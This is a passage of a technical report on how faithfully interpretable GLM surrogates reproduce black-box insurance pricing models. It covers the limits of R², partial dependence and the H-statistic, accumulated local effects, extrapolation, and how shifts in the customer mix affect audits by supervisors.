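The selection of the French drivers doesn't explain the gap. The researchers chose them using the surrogate's predictions, and picking a driver for a high predicted risk tends to favour cases where the surrogate predicts too much, but for this driver it predicted too little. On held-out French data, the surrogate also slightly underestimated actual claims among the drivers with the highest predicted risk, which is consistent with the low figure here.

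Portfolio totals do not show such gaps. The same study adds up the expected claim costs for everyone in each portfolio, using models that had not been trained on the policyholders whose costs they predicted. The surrogate's total was 2.7% below the black box's in France, 2.4% above in Belgium and 2.2% above in Australia.

Each set of three drivers is enough to disprove a claim that the surrogate is always within, say, 10% of its model. But these sets can't show how many real customers face a gap of 30%, because the researchers invented the drivers to illustrate different levels of risk.

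In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn that judging by a few examples risks cherry-picking favourable ones. Cherry-picking seems unlikely here, because two of the six comparisons are so unfavourable. But even if the three customers had been chosen at random, they would be too few to show how closely the surrogate matches the model. If the surrogate were badly wrong for 5% of customers, a random sample of three would include none of them 86% of the time.

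### How a high R² leaves room for large errors

The Belgian GLM can have an R² of 0.94 and still make a 36% error because R² reflects only the average squared error, relative to the variance of the black box's predictions. Suppose a surrogate is exactly right for 99% of customers and wrong by two standard deviations for the other 1%. The average squared error is then 0.01 × 2² = 0.04 times the variance, so R² is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96.

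In money, this could be a portfolio of 100,000 customers whose premiums have a standard deviation of €200. The surrogate is then wrong by €400 for 1,000 people. Very different patterns of error give the same R²:

| Customers with a wrong price | Size of each error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | €40 | 0.96 |
| 4,000 | €200 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | €400 | 0.96 |
| 100 | €1,265 | 0.96 |

A supervisor may be quite content with the first pattern and alarmed by the last, but can't tell from R² which one applies.

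R² limits how common large errors can be. The share of policyholders for whom the surrogate is wrong by at least d standard deviations can't exceed (1 − R²)/d². For the Belgian portfolio, at most 1.5% of policyholders, or about 2,400 people, can have an error of two standard deviations or more. For freMTPL, the limit is 5.5%, or about 37,000 people. The true numbers may be far lower. These limits hold only for the policyholders used to calculate R².

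Even the typical error is larger than a high R² may suggest. The root mean squared error, in standard deviations of the model's predictions, is the square root of 1 − R². This error is 0.10 for the Norwegian portfolio, 0.24 for the Belgian and 0.47 for freMTPL. At an R² of 0.976, the average for the surrogates in Liu and Yang's audit of stroke models, it would be about 0.15.

Dividing by the variance also makes R² hard to compare between portfolios. If the surrogate is wrong by €40 for everybody, R² is 0.96 when premiums have a standard deviation of €200 but 0.84 when they have one of €100. An insurer could raise R² without improving the surrogate by adding very expensive and very cheap customers whose prices the surrogate gets right. The supervisor should therefore also ask for the error in euros and decide which customers to include in the comparison.

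### What a random check can guarantee

A supervisor who can query the black box could test the surrogate on randomly chosen customers. The test needs a definition of disagreement, for example a price gap of more than 5%. Suppose the supervisor checks 3,000 customers and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The supervisor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the two models disagree for at most 1 customer in 1,000. For any sample without a disagreement, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. If the check finds one disagreement, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

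A supervisor can certify such a claim, but it is modest. If an insurer has a million customers, the table could still give the wrong price for up to 1,000 of them, and the check doesn't limit how wrong those prices are.

A random sample can miss small groups entirely. If a group makes up 1 in 10,000 customers, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of including none of its members. The supervisor would need a sample of about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one, and one person is little evidence about the whole group. Sampling each important group separately is more efficient. If 300 customers from a group are sampled and no disagreement is found, the upper limit on that group's disagreement rate is about 1%.

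The guarantee does not apply if the insurer chooses the 3,000 customers or replaces those whose records are incomplete. It also covers only the population that the supervisor sampled, so it may not hold next year if the insurer attracts different customers.

Sampling is often unnecessary. Comparing the models on the entire Belgian portfolio takes 163,210 predictions from each, far fewer than maidrr needs from the GBM for the partial dependence on age alone. An insurer that can build the surrogate can therefore easily list the gap between the two predictions for every existing customer. Random checks are more useful to an outsider with a limited number of queries, or to a supervisor who wants to confirm the insurer's list.

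### Reports that would show more

A list of every gap would show the supervisor the largest errors. A useful summary would give the gap in euros that 95%, 99% and 99.9% of customers fall within, along with the worst case. It should separate customers whose price the table understates from those whose price it overstates. If the black box stays in use, the first group pays more than the table shows. The supervisor could also look at what the worst 100 cases have in common, to see whether the errors are scattered or concentrated in one kind of customer.

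A surrogate may be moderately wrong for an entire group without producing any of the worst cases, so errors by subgroup need separate measures. MIT News describes two that Balagopalan and colleagues developed. One is the difference between overall fidelity and fidelity for the group where it is lowest. The other is the average difference in fidelity across all pairs of groups.

In an invented example, fidelity is the share of customers for whom the surrogate's price is within 5% of the black box's:

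| Age | Share of customers | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 5% | 60% |
| 25 to 64 | 75% | 96% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 95% |
| Everyone | 100% | 94% |

The overall figure is 94%, but the figure for the worst-served group is 34 percentage points lower. The three pairwise differences between groups are 36, 35 and 1 points, an average of 24. Both measures show the problem with young drivers, but they depend on which groups the supervisor chooses to compare. A table by age might not show a problem that affects only young women in rural areas.

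A chart in Henckaerts shows how informative a simple breakdown can be. It compares a GBM's premiums with a GLM's for policyholders of each age. Around age 75, the GBM's premiums were on average 30% lower, because the effect of age begins to rise before 75 in the GLM but only after 75 in the GBM. This GLM was not a surrogate for the GBM, but an insurer could draw the same chart for a surrogate using predictions it already has.

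For decisions such as whether to lend or offer cover, a supervisor also needs to know what share of outcomes would change if the surrogate replaced the black box. A bank might, for example, refuse applicants whose predicted probability of default is 10% or more. One surrogate's predictions could be half a percentage point below the black box's for every applicant, while another's match exactly for 98% of applicants and are 3.5 points too low for the other 2%. The two surrogates would have almost the same average squared error, and therefore almost the same R².

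If the black box puts 4% of applicants between 10% and 10.5%, the first surrogate approves all of them and so changes 4% of the decisions. The second surrogate changes at most 2%. The surrogate with the smaller maximum error therefore matches fewer of the loan decisions. The number of changed decisions depends heavily on how many applicants are close to the threshold, which R² does not measure.

Dembinsky and colleagues sort the measures in the literature into 41 groups and find no consensus on which to use, and the SOA notes that there is no clear definition of a good surrogate. The insurance studies rely mostly on portfolio-wide scores and a few invented drivers. A supervisor who wants the largest errors, the errors by group or the share of changed decisions will therefore have to ask for them, and set the tolerance and the groups before the insurer calculates the results.

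## What does partial dependence average away?

A black box can charge some customers twice as much as others while the partial dependence of every input is flat. Suppose it sets prices from two inputs, age and place, and that these four kinds of customer are equally common:

| | Town | Country | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| Old | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Average | 150 | 150 | 150 |

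If everyone's age is set to young, the half who live in town get a price of 200 and the half who live in the country get 100, so the average is 150. If everyone's age is set to old, the two prices swap and the average is still 150. The partial dependence curve for age is therefore flat, and the curve for place is flat for the same reason.

A single group reproduces a flat curve exactly, so maidrr drops both inputs at any λ above zero. Henckaerts and colleagues' published algorithm then searches for interactions only among the inputs it has kept. None are left, so it never tests the pair that determines every price. If the prices match the actual costs, the finished GLM predicts 150 for every customer, which is wrong by 50 each time, and its R² is 0.

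A GLM could represent these prices with a single category for "young in town or old in the country", but maidrr doesn't search for it.

Exact cancellation like this is unusual, but one flat curve is enough to hide the interaction. If 60% of each age group live in town, the partial dependence is 160 for the young and 140 for the old, while the curve for place is still flat. Maidrr can keep age, but it drops place and again doesn't test the pair. The table then shows the young paying 14% more than the old, even though the black box charges the young half as much as the old in the country.

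### Splitting a model into its parts

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) gives a general account of what the averages leave out. It splits a prediction function into a constant, main effects, two-way effects and higher ones. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, write it like this:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k) + …

The constant f₀ is the average prediction. The main effect of an input is its partial dependence minus f₀. A two-way effect is the partial dependence of two inputs together, minus f₀ and both main effects, and higher-order effects follow the same pattern. In the opening example, f₀ is 150, both main effects are zero, and the two-way effect is either +50 or −50.

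When the inputs are independent, the variance of the predictions is the sum of the variances of these parts, as Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, explain. A surrogate that adds up only some of the parts can't reproduce the variance of the rest, so

R² ≤ 1 − (variance of the omitted parts) / (total variance)

In the opening example, the limit for a surrogate with only main effects is 0. When 60% live in town, the main effect of age has a variance of 100 out of a total of 2,500, so the limit is 0.04.

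Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, constructed a case with three independent inputs:

f = x₁² × x₂ × (1 + x₃)

Here x₁ averages 0, while x₂ and x₃ both average −1. The factor 1 + x₃ therefore averages zero, and the partial dependence of x₁ is zero everywhere even though the prediction depends on its square. They fitted several kinds of model to 100,000 simulated points, including XGBoost, and every one had an almost flat curve for x₁. With the standard deviations they chose (1, 1.5 and 0.8), the variance splits as follows:

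| Part | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| x₃ alone | 10% |
| x₁ with x₃ | 21% |
| x₂ with x₃ | 23% |
| All three together | 46% |

A surrogate with only main effects can reach an R² of at most 0.10, while one that includes every pairwise interaction can reach 0.54. Maidrr would keep x₃ and drop the other two variables because their partial dependence curves are flat. That would leave no pairs to test, so its surrogate could not exceed 0.10.

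Three-way effects can also arise in the insurance models. The trees in the GBMs that Henckaerts and colleagues trained can combine three inputs, while a maidrr table can combine at most two. The Belgian GLM's R² of 0.94 limits how much this can matter overall, because everything the GLM missed, including interactions, accounted for 6% of the variation. In the opening example, the supervisor would notice the problem at once from an R² of 0, but not from the flat curves alone.

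### What the H-statistic measures

Maidrr ranks pairs by the H-statistic, whose square is the share of a pair's combined effect that comes from the interaction. For age and place in the opening example, this share is 1, so maidrr would have found their interaction if it had tested the pair. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, but if four inputs drop out, maidrr tests only the 15 pairs formed by the remaining six.

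H² measures an interaction as a share of the variance in the pair's own combined effect, so it is a poor guide to the interaction's size in euros. Suppose the combined effect of fuel type and coverage on the price has a standard deviation of €2 and an H² of 0.5, while that of age and engine power has a standard deviation of €100 and an H² of 0.04. The interaction then has a standard deviation of about €1.40 for fuel and coverage and €20 for age and power, yet fuel and coverage rank higher by H². The cut-off can therefore exclude age and power, and no later step brings an excluded pair back.

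Friedman and Popescu pointed out this limitation when they introduced the statistic in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). To find the most influential interactions, they suggested dividing by the variance of the whole model's predictions instead of the pair's.

The ratio can also be high for pairs of inputs that don't matter. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes a GBM trained on simulated data with a known interaction between two inputs. The H-statistic failed to detect the interaction and ranked two pairs of irrelevant inputs highest. This is probably because the combined effect of two irrelevant inputs is close to zero, so noise can make up most of it. Maidrr partly protects against this by testing only the inputs it has kept. Dividing by the variance of the whole model would give similar protection without excluding inputs whose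 average effect is flat.

*Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, notes that there is no critical value above which an interaction counts as real. Maidrr's cut-off is relative, so if ten pairs had equal H-statistics, a cut-off at half of the total would keep six and exclude four, no matter how strong all ten were. To get a reference point, Friedman and Popescu proposed simulating data without interactions, retraining the model on them, and seeing how large the statistic gets by chance. They repeated this ten times in their example. An insurer could do the same, but an outsider who can only query the black box can't retrain it.

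Another version of the statistic would be more useful to a supervisor. It measures the share of the model's total variance that comes from interactions between one input and all the others. For x₁ in Liu and Hiabu's function, that share is 67%, although x₁'s partial dependence curve is flat. If the insurer reported this share for every dropped input, the supervisor could distinguish inputs that the black box hardly uses from inputs whose effects cancel out when averaged.

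One reason for testing few pairs is the amount of computation required. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), the calculation takes so many predictions that analysts often run it on a random sample, which can make the result unstable. For tree-based models, *Woodelf++* (2026) offers a fast algorithm for partial dependence and for interactions among any number of inputs, so an insurer with a GBM has less excuse for leaving pairs untested.

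Even a reliable interaction score doesn't show where in an input's range the interaction is strong or what shape it has, as *VINE* (2019) points out. A supervisor would still need the predictions for each combination of values.

### Adding and multiplying

Maidrr calculates partial dependence and the H-statistic from the predictions themselves, but an insurance GLM usually adds its effects on the log scale, which means that it multiplies them. Two effects that simply multiply look like an interaction to a method that adds. The reverse is also true, as two invented black boxes show:

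| | Multiplying black box | Adding black box |
|---|---|---|
| Old, country | 100 | 100 |
| Old, town | 150 | 200 |
| Young, country | 200 | 200 |
| Young, town | 300 | 300 |
| H² | 0.03 | 0 |

The multiplying black box doubles the price for the young and raises it by half in town. A GLM with a log link reproduces all four prices without an interaction. H² is still above zero, because adding the average effects gives 287.5 for the young in town instead of 300. If each effect tripled the price, H² would be 0.11. Ranking pairs by H² can therefore put such a pair within the cut-off in place of one whose interaction the GLM needs.

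The adding black box charges 100 more for youth and 100 more for town. H² is 0, so the pair ranks last, but the GLM still needs an interaction between them. Without one, a Poisson GLM fitted to these four prices gives 112.5, 187.5, 187.5 and 312.5, which is 12.5% too high for the customers with the lowest price.

Partial dependence curves for single variables cause fewer problems. Liu and Hiabu show that when a model is purely multiplicative, each curve has the same shape as the true factor. In the multiplicative black box, the averages are 250 for the young and 125 for the old, which gives the correct ratio of 2.

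The remedy is to take logarithms of the predictions before averaging them. For Poisson models, *Surrogate Modeling with MID in R*, an actuarial guide to the midr package, uses the log scale to measure the share of the variation in predictions that its surrogate misses. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) makes the equivalent change for models that predict yes or no. A good score on the log scale means small percentage errors, so a supervisor who cares about errors in euros also needs the ordinary R². Logarithms don't help with the opening example, because every average still combines one price of 100 with one of 200.

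### Rare values

Maidrr can also lose an effect that is clear in the partial dependence curve, because it weights rare values so lightly that they barely affect the number of groups.

The 16 Belgian policyholders aged 18 have a weight of about 0.0001. At the λ that Henckaerts and colleagues selected for this portfolio, 0.000042, a sixth age group adds about 0.0000033 to the penalty. Giving 18-year-olds their own group would justify that increase only if merging them with neighbouring ages shifted their figure by about 0.18 claims a year, which is roughly the demonstration GBM's average prediction for that age.

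Henckaerts and colleagues intended the procedure to concentrate on common values. This makes sense for a tariff, because an error at a rare age costs the insurer little in total, and there are few claims to estimate a separate coefficient from. But the merged row may be useless to a supervisor who wants to know what 18-year-olds would pay under the black box. The unweighted search for boundaries helps a little, since a very unusual value can still get its own group. A supervisor can't rely on this, but could ask for the partial dependence at each age before the merging.

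### Individual curves and regions

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing one curve per person, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. In the opening example, each town customer's curve falls from 200 to 100 between young and old, and each country customer's curve rises from 100 to 200. Their average is the flat line at 150. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) makes the same point about engineering models, where differing slopes show that the effect of one input depends on the others.

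ICE needs no predictions beyond those used for partial dependence. The 12.7 million predictions behind the Belgian curve for age already contain one curve per policyholder, which the software averages. Nobody can read that many lines on a plot, but the insurer could report their spread. In the opening example, growing old changes the price by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 100 across policyholders. A large spread next to a small average is a clear sign of cancellation, but it doesn't identify the other input involved. On the price scale, the curves also spread out when effects merely multiply.

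Regional methods search for the other input by dividing the customers into regions within which the individual curves are nearly parallel. They then report a separate average for each region. When the opening example is split by place, growing old lowers the price by 100 in town and raises it by 100 in the country. Herbinger and colleagues use a similar example, the function 3x₁x₂ with x₂ equal to 1 or −1. The average effect of x₁ is zero overall, but 3x₁ in the region where x₂ is 1 and −3x₁ in the region where x₂ is −1.

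Laberge and colleagues find the regions with a decision tree, which at each step makes the split that most reduces the error of describing the model by its main effects. Their method also suggests a simple check that compares two measures of an input's importance, the variance of its partial dependence curve and how much the predictions change when random values replace the input. For age in the opening example, the first measure is 0, but the second is 2,500, the entire variance of the prices. The two agree when there are no interactions, so a gap between them points to an interaction that the curve doesn't show.

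The tree can also miss interactions. Suppose three inputs, each with two equally common values, determine the price, and changing any one of them switches it between 100 and 200. Within any region defined by one input, the effects of the other two still cancel out, as in the opening example. No single split reduces the error, so the search has no basis for choosing the first one. The regions can also vary with the sample. Laberge and colleagues used 600 data points at a time to keep the computation manageable, and repeated it with five random seeds. For a GLM surrogate, each region adds another table based on fewer customers.

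### Fitting additive models to the predictions

An auditor can instead fit all the curves together to the black box's predictions, as the midr package does. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2023) compares this approach with partial dependence for neural networks trained on five datasets. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018), reports fidelity as the root mean squared difference from the network's output, so lower values mean a closer match.

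| Dataset | Curves fitted to the predictions | Sum of partial dependence curves |
|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Loan scores | 1.74 | 3.85 |
| Telescope signals | 1.78 | 3.17 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Consumer credit | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The fitted curves were closer on all five, and on the loan scores they cut the error by more than half. If the inputs were independent, both approaches would give the same curves with enough data, because the main effects would then be the best additive fit. So much of the gap probably comes from correlated inputs.

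Fitting the curves together doesn't recover effects that cancel. In the opening example, the best additive fit still predicts 150 for everybody. Tan and colleagues tested this with a simulated function that contained the product x₁x₂, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The product left no visible trace in the curves for x₁ and x₂, whichever method produced them. The omission did show up in the fidelity score. In the 2018 version, the surrogate's error was 0.08 for a network trained on a function without interactions and 0.35 for one trained on the same function with this product and two other interactions added.

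The surrogate therefore needs pairs of variables as well. For bike rentals, adding them lowered the error in predicting actual rentals from 0.98 to 0.60, compared with 0.38 for the network. For loans, the error fell from 2.35 to 2.13, compared with 1.91 for the network. On the other three datasets, adding pairs made almost no difference.

*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2026) describes how software of this kind selects pairs of inputs. The software fits the main effects first, then searches for pairs that improve on them. Neither input needs a strong main effect, so the software could find the pair of age and place in the opening example, where the main effects leave an error of 50 for everybody.

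More terms make a surrogate harder to read. Tan and colleagues gave 50 people with some training in machine learning different explanations of the bike-rental network. Of those who saw five additive curves, 45% ranked the inputs correctly by importance and 33% found an error in the data. Of those who saw a four-level decision tree, which can show interactions, none ranked the inputs correctly and 8% found the error. The groups were small, but the result suggests why an insurer might prefer a short additive table even if it leaves out interactions.

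Including a pair also changes how one should read the rows for its two inputs. The same prices can have several correct tables, as Krúpová and colleagues warn for additive models with interactions. Here are two GLMs that both reproduce the opening example exactly:

| Base case | Young | Other place | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, country: 200 | × 0.5 | Town: × 0.5 | × 4 |
| Old, town: 100 | × 2 | Country: × 2 | × 0.25 |

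Being young halves the price in one table and doubles it in the other. Each effect holds only for customers in the same place as that table's base case. A supervisor who reads the age row without the interaction could therefore draw opposite conclusions from two equally faithful surrogates. The insurer can avoid this by listing the price for each combination of age and place, since those prices don't depend on the base case.

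## What happens on cases unlike the data the surrogate was built on?

A table with a price for every combination of inputs also covers combinations that no customer has. Such cases cause problems at three stages. While building the surrogate, the insurer queries the black box about people who could not exist. Once the system is in use, the two models may give very different prices to an applicant who is unlike anyone in the data. Over the years, the mix of customers shifts, so cases that were rare when the supervisor approved the surrogate may become common.

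### Impossible people in the averages

When the modeller sets everybody's age to 18 to calculate partial dependence, a 50-year-old with 30 years of driving experience becomes an 18-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. The black box returns a price for this person too, and that price counts as much in the average as a real 18-year-old's. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that a similar procedure, applied to a model that uses sex and pregnancy, evaluates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

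Predictions for impossible people can determine the result. Consider an invented portfolio with three kinds of customer:

| Customer | Share | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18, new driver | 10% | 300 |
| Aged 60, new driver | 10% | 200 |
| Aged 60, 30 years of experience | 80% | 100 |

The partial dependence at age 60 is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100, or 120. At age 18, 80% of the average comes from 18-year-olds with 30 years of experience, for whom there are no data. The result therefore depends on what the black box happens to predict for them:

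| Prediction for the impossible group | Partial dependence at 18 | Compared with age 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 | 17% higher |
| 150 | 180 | 50% higher |
| 300 | 300 | 150% higher |

Three black-box models could match one another's prices for every real customer and still have very different age curves. In the real data, younger and older customers can be compared directly only among new drivers, where the young pay 50% more.

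The problem arises because age and experience are correlated. If they were independent, the portfolio would contain every combination, and the black box would have learned from real examples of each. Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation affects an importance measure that shuffles one input's values and records how much the model's error grows. Shuffling creates the same kind of artificial case as partial dependence. Their simulated outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs, two of them strongly correlated. Those two had the same weight as three others, so all five should have ranked equally. For random forests and neural networks, the measure ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a larger weight. It ranked the inputs correctly for linear models, and for all three kinds of model when the correlation was removed. The error requires both correlated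 inputs and a flexible model, and insurance pricing often has both.

In a second simulation, only one of two correlated inputs affected the outcome. Where there were no data, each tree in the forest based its prediction on real cases that resembled the artificial case in only one input, so the forest's predictions also depended on the irrelevant input. The main problem with neural networks was instability, because networks from repeated training runs disagreed most where there were no data.

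### Measuring an effect in small steps

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), which avoid most of these artificial cases. The modeller cuts the range of ages into narrow slices, such as 40 to 42. For each policyholder in a slice, the black box predicts the price at both ends of it, with all other inputs unchanged. The average difference is the local effect of age in that slice, and adding up the local effects from the youngest slice onwards gives the curve:

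ALE_j(v) = Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i [ f(z_k, other inputs of i) − f(z_k−1, other inputs of i) ]

The outer sum runs over the slices up to value v, and the inner sum runs over the n_k policyholders in slice k, which extends from z_{k−1} to z_k. The modeller then shifts the curve so that it averages zero. The calculation changes the age of a 41-year-old with 20 years of experience by at most a year, which leaves a plausible combination of age and experience.

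Averaging the prices of the real customers at each age is a simpler way to avoid impossible people, but it mixes the effect of age with that of experience. Suppose the black box charges 500 − 2 × age − 5 × years of experience, and a typical customer started driving at 18. The typical price falls from 450 at age 20 to 170 at age 60, a drop of 280, of which age accounts for only 80. ALE gives the correct 80, because each two-year step in age lowers the price by 4 whatever a person's experience. Partial dependence would also give 80 if the black box followed the same formula for impossible people, but a tree-based model usually wouldn't.

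Apley compared the methods on 200 simulated cases with two closely correlated inputs and a known formula. For a regression tree, partial dependence was far too high at low values of one input, while ALE stayed close to the truth. Apley then trained a neural network on each of 50 new samples. The networks' cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, about as high as the noise allowed. ALE was close to the true effects every time, but partial dependence was too inaccurate to be of much use on many of the samples. So a black box can predict real cases almost perfectly and still have a misleading partial dependence curve.

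ALE also requires less computation, because it takes two predictions per policyholder regardless of the number of slices. For age in the Belgian portfolio, that is about 326,000 predictions instead of 12.7 million.

Borgonovo and colleagues still count ALE among the methods that extrapolate, because it moves people to the edges of their slice. Narrower slices reduce the problem but contain fewer people, so the curve gets noisier. ALE also needs values in order, so the modeller would first have to choose an order for makes of car. ALE and partial dependence can also disagree for reasons unrelated to extrapolation. Apley shows that if the prediction is the product of two positively correlated inputs that each average zero, partial dependence is flat while ALE is U-shaped. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful and recommends looking at the pair together.

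### Does this affect maidrr?

Henckaerts and colleagues acknowledge that partial dependence can mislead when inputs are correlated, and they checked for this in the French pricingame portfolio. In that portfolio, the cars' weight, value, top speed and horsepower rise together, and all four tend to be lower for older cars. The partial dependence and ALE curves for these four inputs and the car's age were very similar where there were many cars, but one curve sometimes lay above the other where there were few. Henckaerts and colleagues argue that these shifts do no harm, because maidrr uses the curves only for grouping and gives rare values little weight.

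The GLM's coefficients are well defended because the final fit uses the claims of real policyholders. Impossible people can influence where the categories begin and end, but not directly what each one costs. Shifting the whole curve wouldn't change the grouping, but shifting one sparse stretch could, because it changes the distance between that stretch and its neighbours. The weights don't fully prevent this, since the search for the boundaries doesn't use them.

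The check covered only partial dependence for single inputs, on one portfolio and one GBM with shallow trees. Maidrr also uses partial dependence for pairs of inputs to choose and group interactions. Setting two inputs at once can create unrealistic cases, such as very light cars with very high horsepower. The check also did not include drivers' ages and claims histories, where an artificial 18-year-old may have a no-claims record that takes decades to earn.

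The defence doesn't apply when a supervisor reads the curves as a description of the black box, for example when an insurer files one plot for each input. It also doesn't apply to xspliner, which puts the curve itself into the GLM. In both cases the height of the curve matters, and impossible combinations of inputs can change it.

An auditor can avoid impossible people by fitting the surrogate to the black box's predictions for real policyholders, as Hooker and Mentch recommend. Burger shows that the choice of cases can change a surrogate's coefficients even when it barely affects fidelity. Burger fitted local surrogates to a random forest, first on real census records and then on the same records with each column shuffled separately. The average squared error on other real records was nearly the same, at 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the input with the largest coefficient changed for 20% of the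 people whose predictions Burger was explaining. With a fresh draw of real records instead of shuffled ones, it changed for 8%.

### Beyond the edge of the data

Models that agree on existing customers can behave very differently on new ones:

| | Value beyond the observed range | New combination of familiar values |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped GLM | Same effect as the outermost group | Multiplies the separate effects; may have no coefficient if the two inputs interact |
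| Tree model | Constant beyond the last split | Depends on which splits the trees happen to use |
| Neural network | Usually keeps rising or falling | Depends on the training run |

A tree splits the range of an input at a finite number of points, so all values beyond the last split are treated the same. *TabularMath* (2026), which tests how well models extrapolate from tables of numbers, describes tree ensembles as unable to predict above the largest outcome in the training data. This is strictly true of a random forest, which averages outcomes. A GBM adds up corrections and can go slightly higher, but its prediction also stays constant as the input moves beyond the last split.

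Outside the range of their training data, neural networks tend to continue in a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves this for a simple network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Beyond the training range, the network's predictions quickly become linear in any direction from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

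Suppose an insurer's data contain cars with a power of up to 200, and the price rises by €2 per unit to reach €500 at the top. The GLM uses groups 20 units wide, so its highest group pays about €480. Somebody then wants to insure an electric car with a power of 400:

| Model | Price at 200 | Price at 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped GLM | €480 | €480 |
| GBM | €500 | €500 |
| Neural network | €500 | €900 |

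If the network predicts the logarithm of the price, as is common for insurance models, the straight line becomes exponential growth and the price at 400 is about €1,110. A GLM surrogate's R² doesn't depend on the black box's predictions for cars that no policyholder owns. The GBM and the network give existing customers the same prices, so the surrogate would have the same R² for either.

The GLM stays close to the GBM here because both models' predictions are flat beyond the range of the data, so their agreement isn't evidence that €500 is the right price for the electric car. The two models can disagree on a new combination of features. Suppose youth doubles the price and a powerful car raises it by half, but no young customer in the data has a powerful car. A GLM without an interaction triples the base price for a young driver with a powerful car. A single decision tree might group that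 driver with other young drivers, at twice the base price, or with other drivers of powerful cars, at one and a half times.

A model's accuracy on cases like its training data is also a poor guide to its accuracy on other cases. In a synthetic example in *More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (2021), a decision tree did better than linear regression on cases like the training data but much worse on cases unlike it. Collecting more data of the same kind may not help much either. *TabularMath* increased the training data for TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tables, from 32 rows to 2,048. The share of correct answers rose from 16% to 62% on cases like the training data, but only from 3% to 8% on cases outside its range.

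### When the mix of customers changes

Fidelity can fall even if nobody touches either model. In an earlier example, a surrogate was exactly right for 99% of customers and wrong by two standard deviations for the other 1%, which gave an R² of 0.96. Suppose the insurer launches an app that attracts more of this 1%. If the spread of the black box's predictions stays the same, R² falls in proportion:

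| Share of customers misjudged | R² |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0 |

In practice, the variance of the predictions may change too. If the new customers have unusually high or low prices, the variance grows and R² falls less. With 10% of customers misjudged and a variance 50% larger, R² would be 0.73. The misjudged customers would still face the same error in euros, which is another reason to report errors in money.

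Burger gives the general rule as a formula:

overall error = Σ (share of cases in region) × (average error in region)

This explains why the overall error of Burger's local surrogates for a small neural network was only half their error near the points they were meant to explain. Only 4% of test cases were near those points, while 78% were far away, where the error was 0.044. Swapping those two shares would raise the overall error from 0.054 to about 0.102.

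Burger also reports a measure called Target-Model Skill, which compares the surrogate's error with that of a simple reference:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's error) / (reference's error)

The skill equals R² when the reference is the black box's average prediction on the same cases. Burger used a constant very close to that average. The skill was 0.74 over all test cases but 0.26 near the points of interest. Both numbers are correct, but an insurer that reports only the first could give a supervisor a false impression of how well the surrogate explains those points.

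### When the price selects the customers

The model's own output can also change the mix of cases. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies surrogates that replace costly experiments in the search for new materials or better machine-learning models. Researchers pick the candidate that the surrogate scores highest out of many, which favours candidates it overrates. If the surrogate badly overrates 1% of candidates, a random check finds an error rate of 1%, but the best-scoring of 100 candidates could be one of these up to 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

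Whether a surrogate's top choice is overrated depends on where its errors are. Ma and Zhao trained two surrogates with the same method, and random checks found that they overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of candidates. When picking the best of 1,000, one never chose an overrated candidate and the other always did. R² was not a reliable guide either, since its rank correlation with the quality of the final choice was only 0.33 across 72 surrogates for one task. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend an audit that imitates actual use, in which the auditor repeatedly draws a set of candidates, lets the surrogate choose one, and checks only that one.

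Insurance customers compare prices, which affects which quotes become policies. Suppose 100,000 people ask for a quote, and for 1,000 of them the black box's price is far below both the price in the surrogate's table and competitors' prices. If half of these people buy a policy, against 5% of the others, they make up 500 of the 5,450 new customers, or 9%. An error that affected 1% of quotes then affects 9% of new policies, much as in the example of the app.

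If the black box charges 1,000 people far more than the table shows, most of them will buy elsewhere and never appear in the portfolio. Fidelity measured on policyholders would then be higher than fidelity measured on everyone who asked for a price. A supervisor should therefore request scores for all quotes as well as for policies sold.

### Why approval should expire

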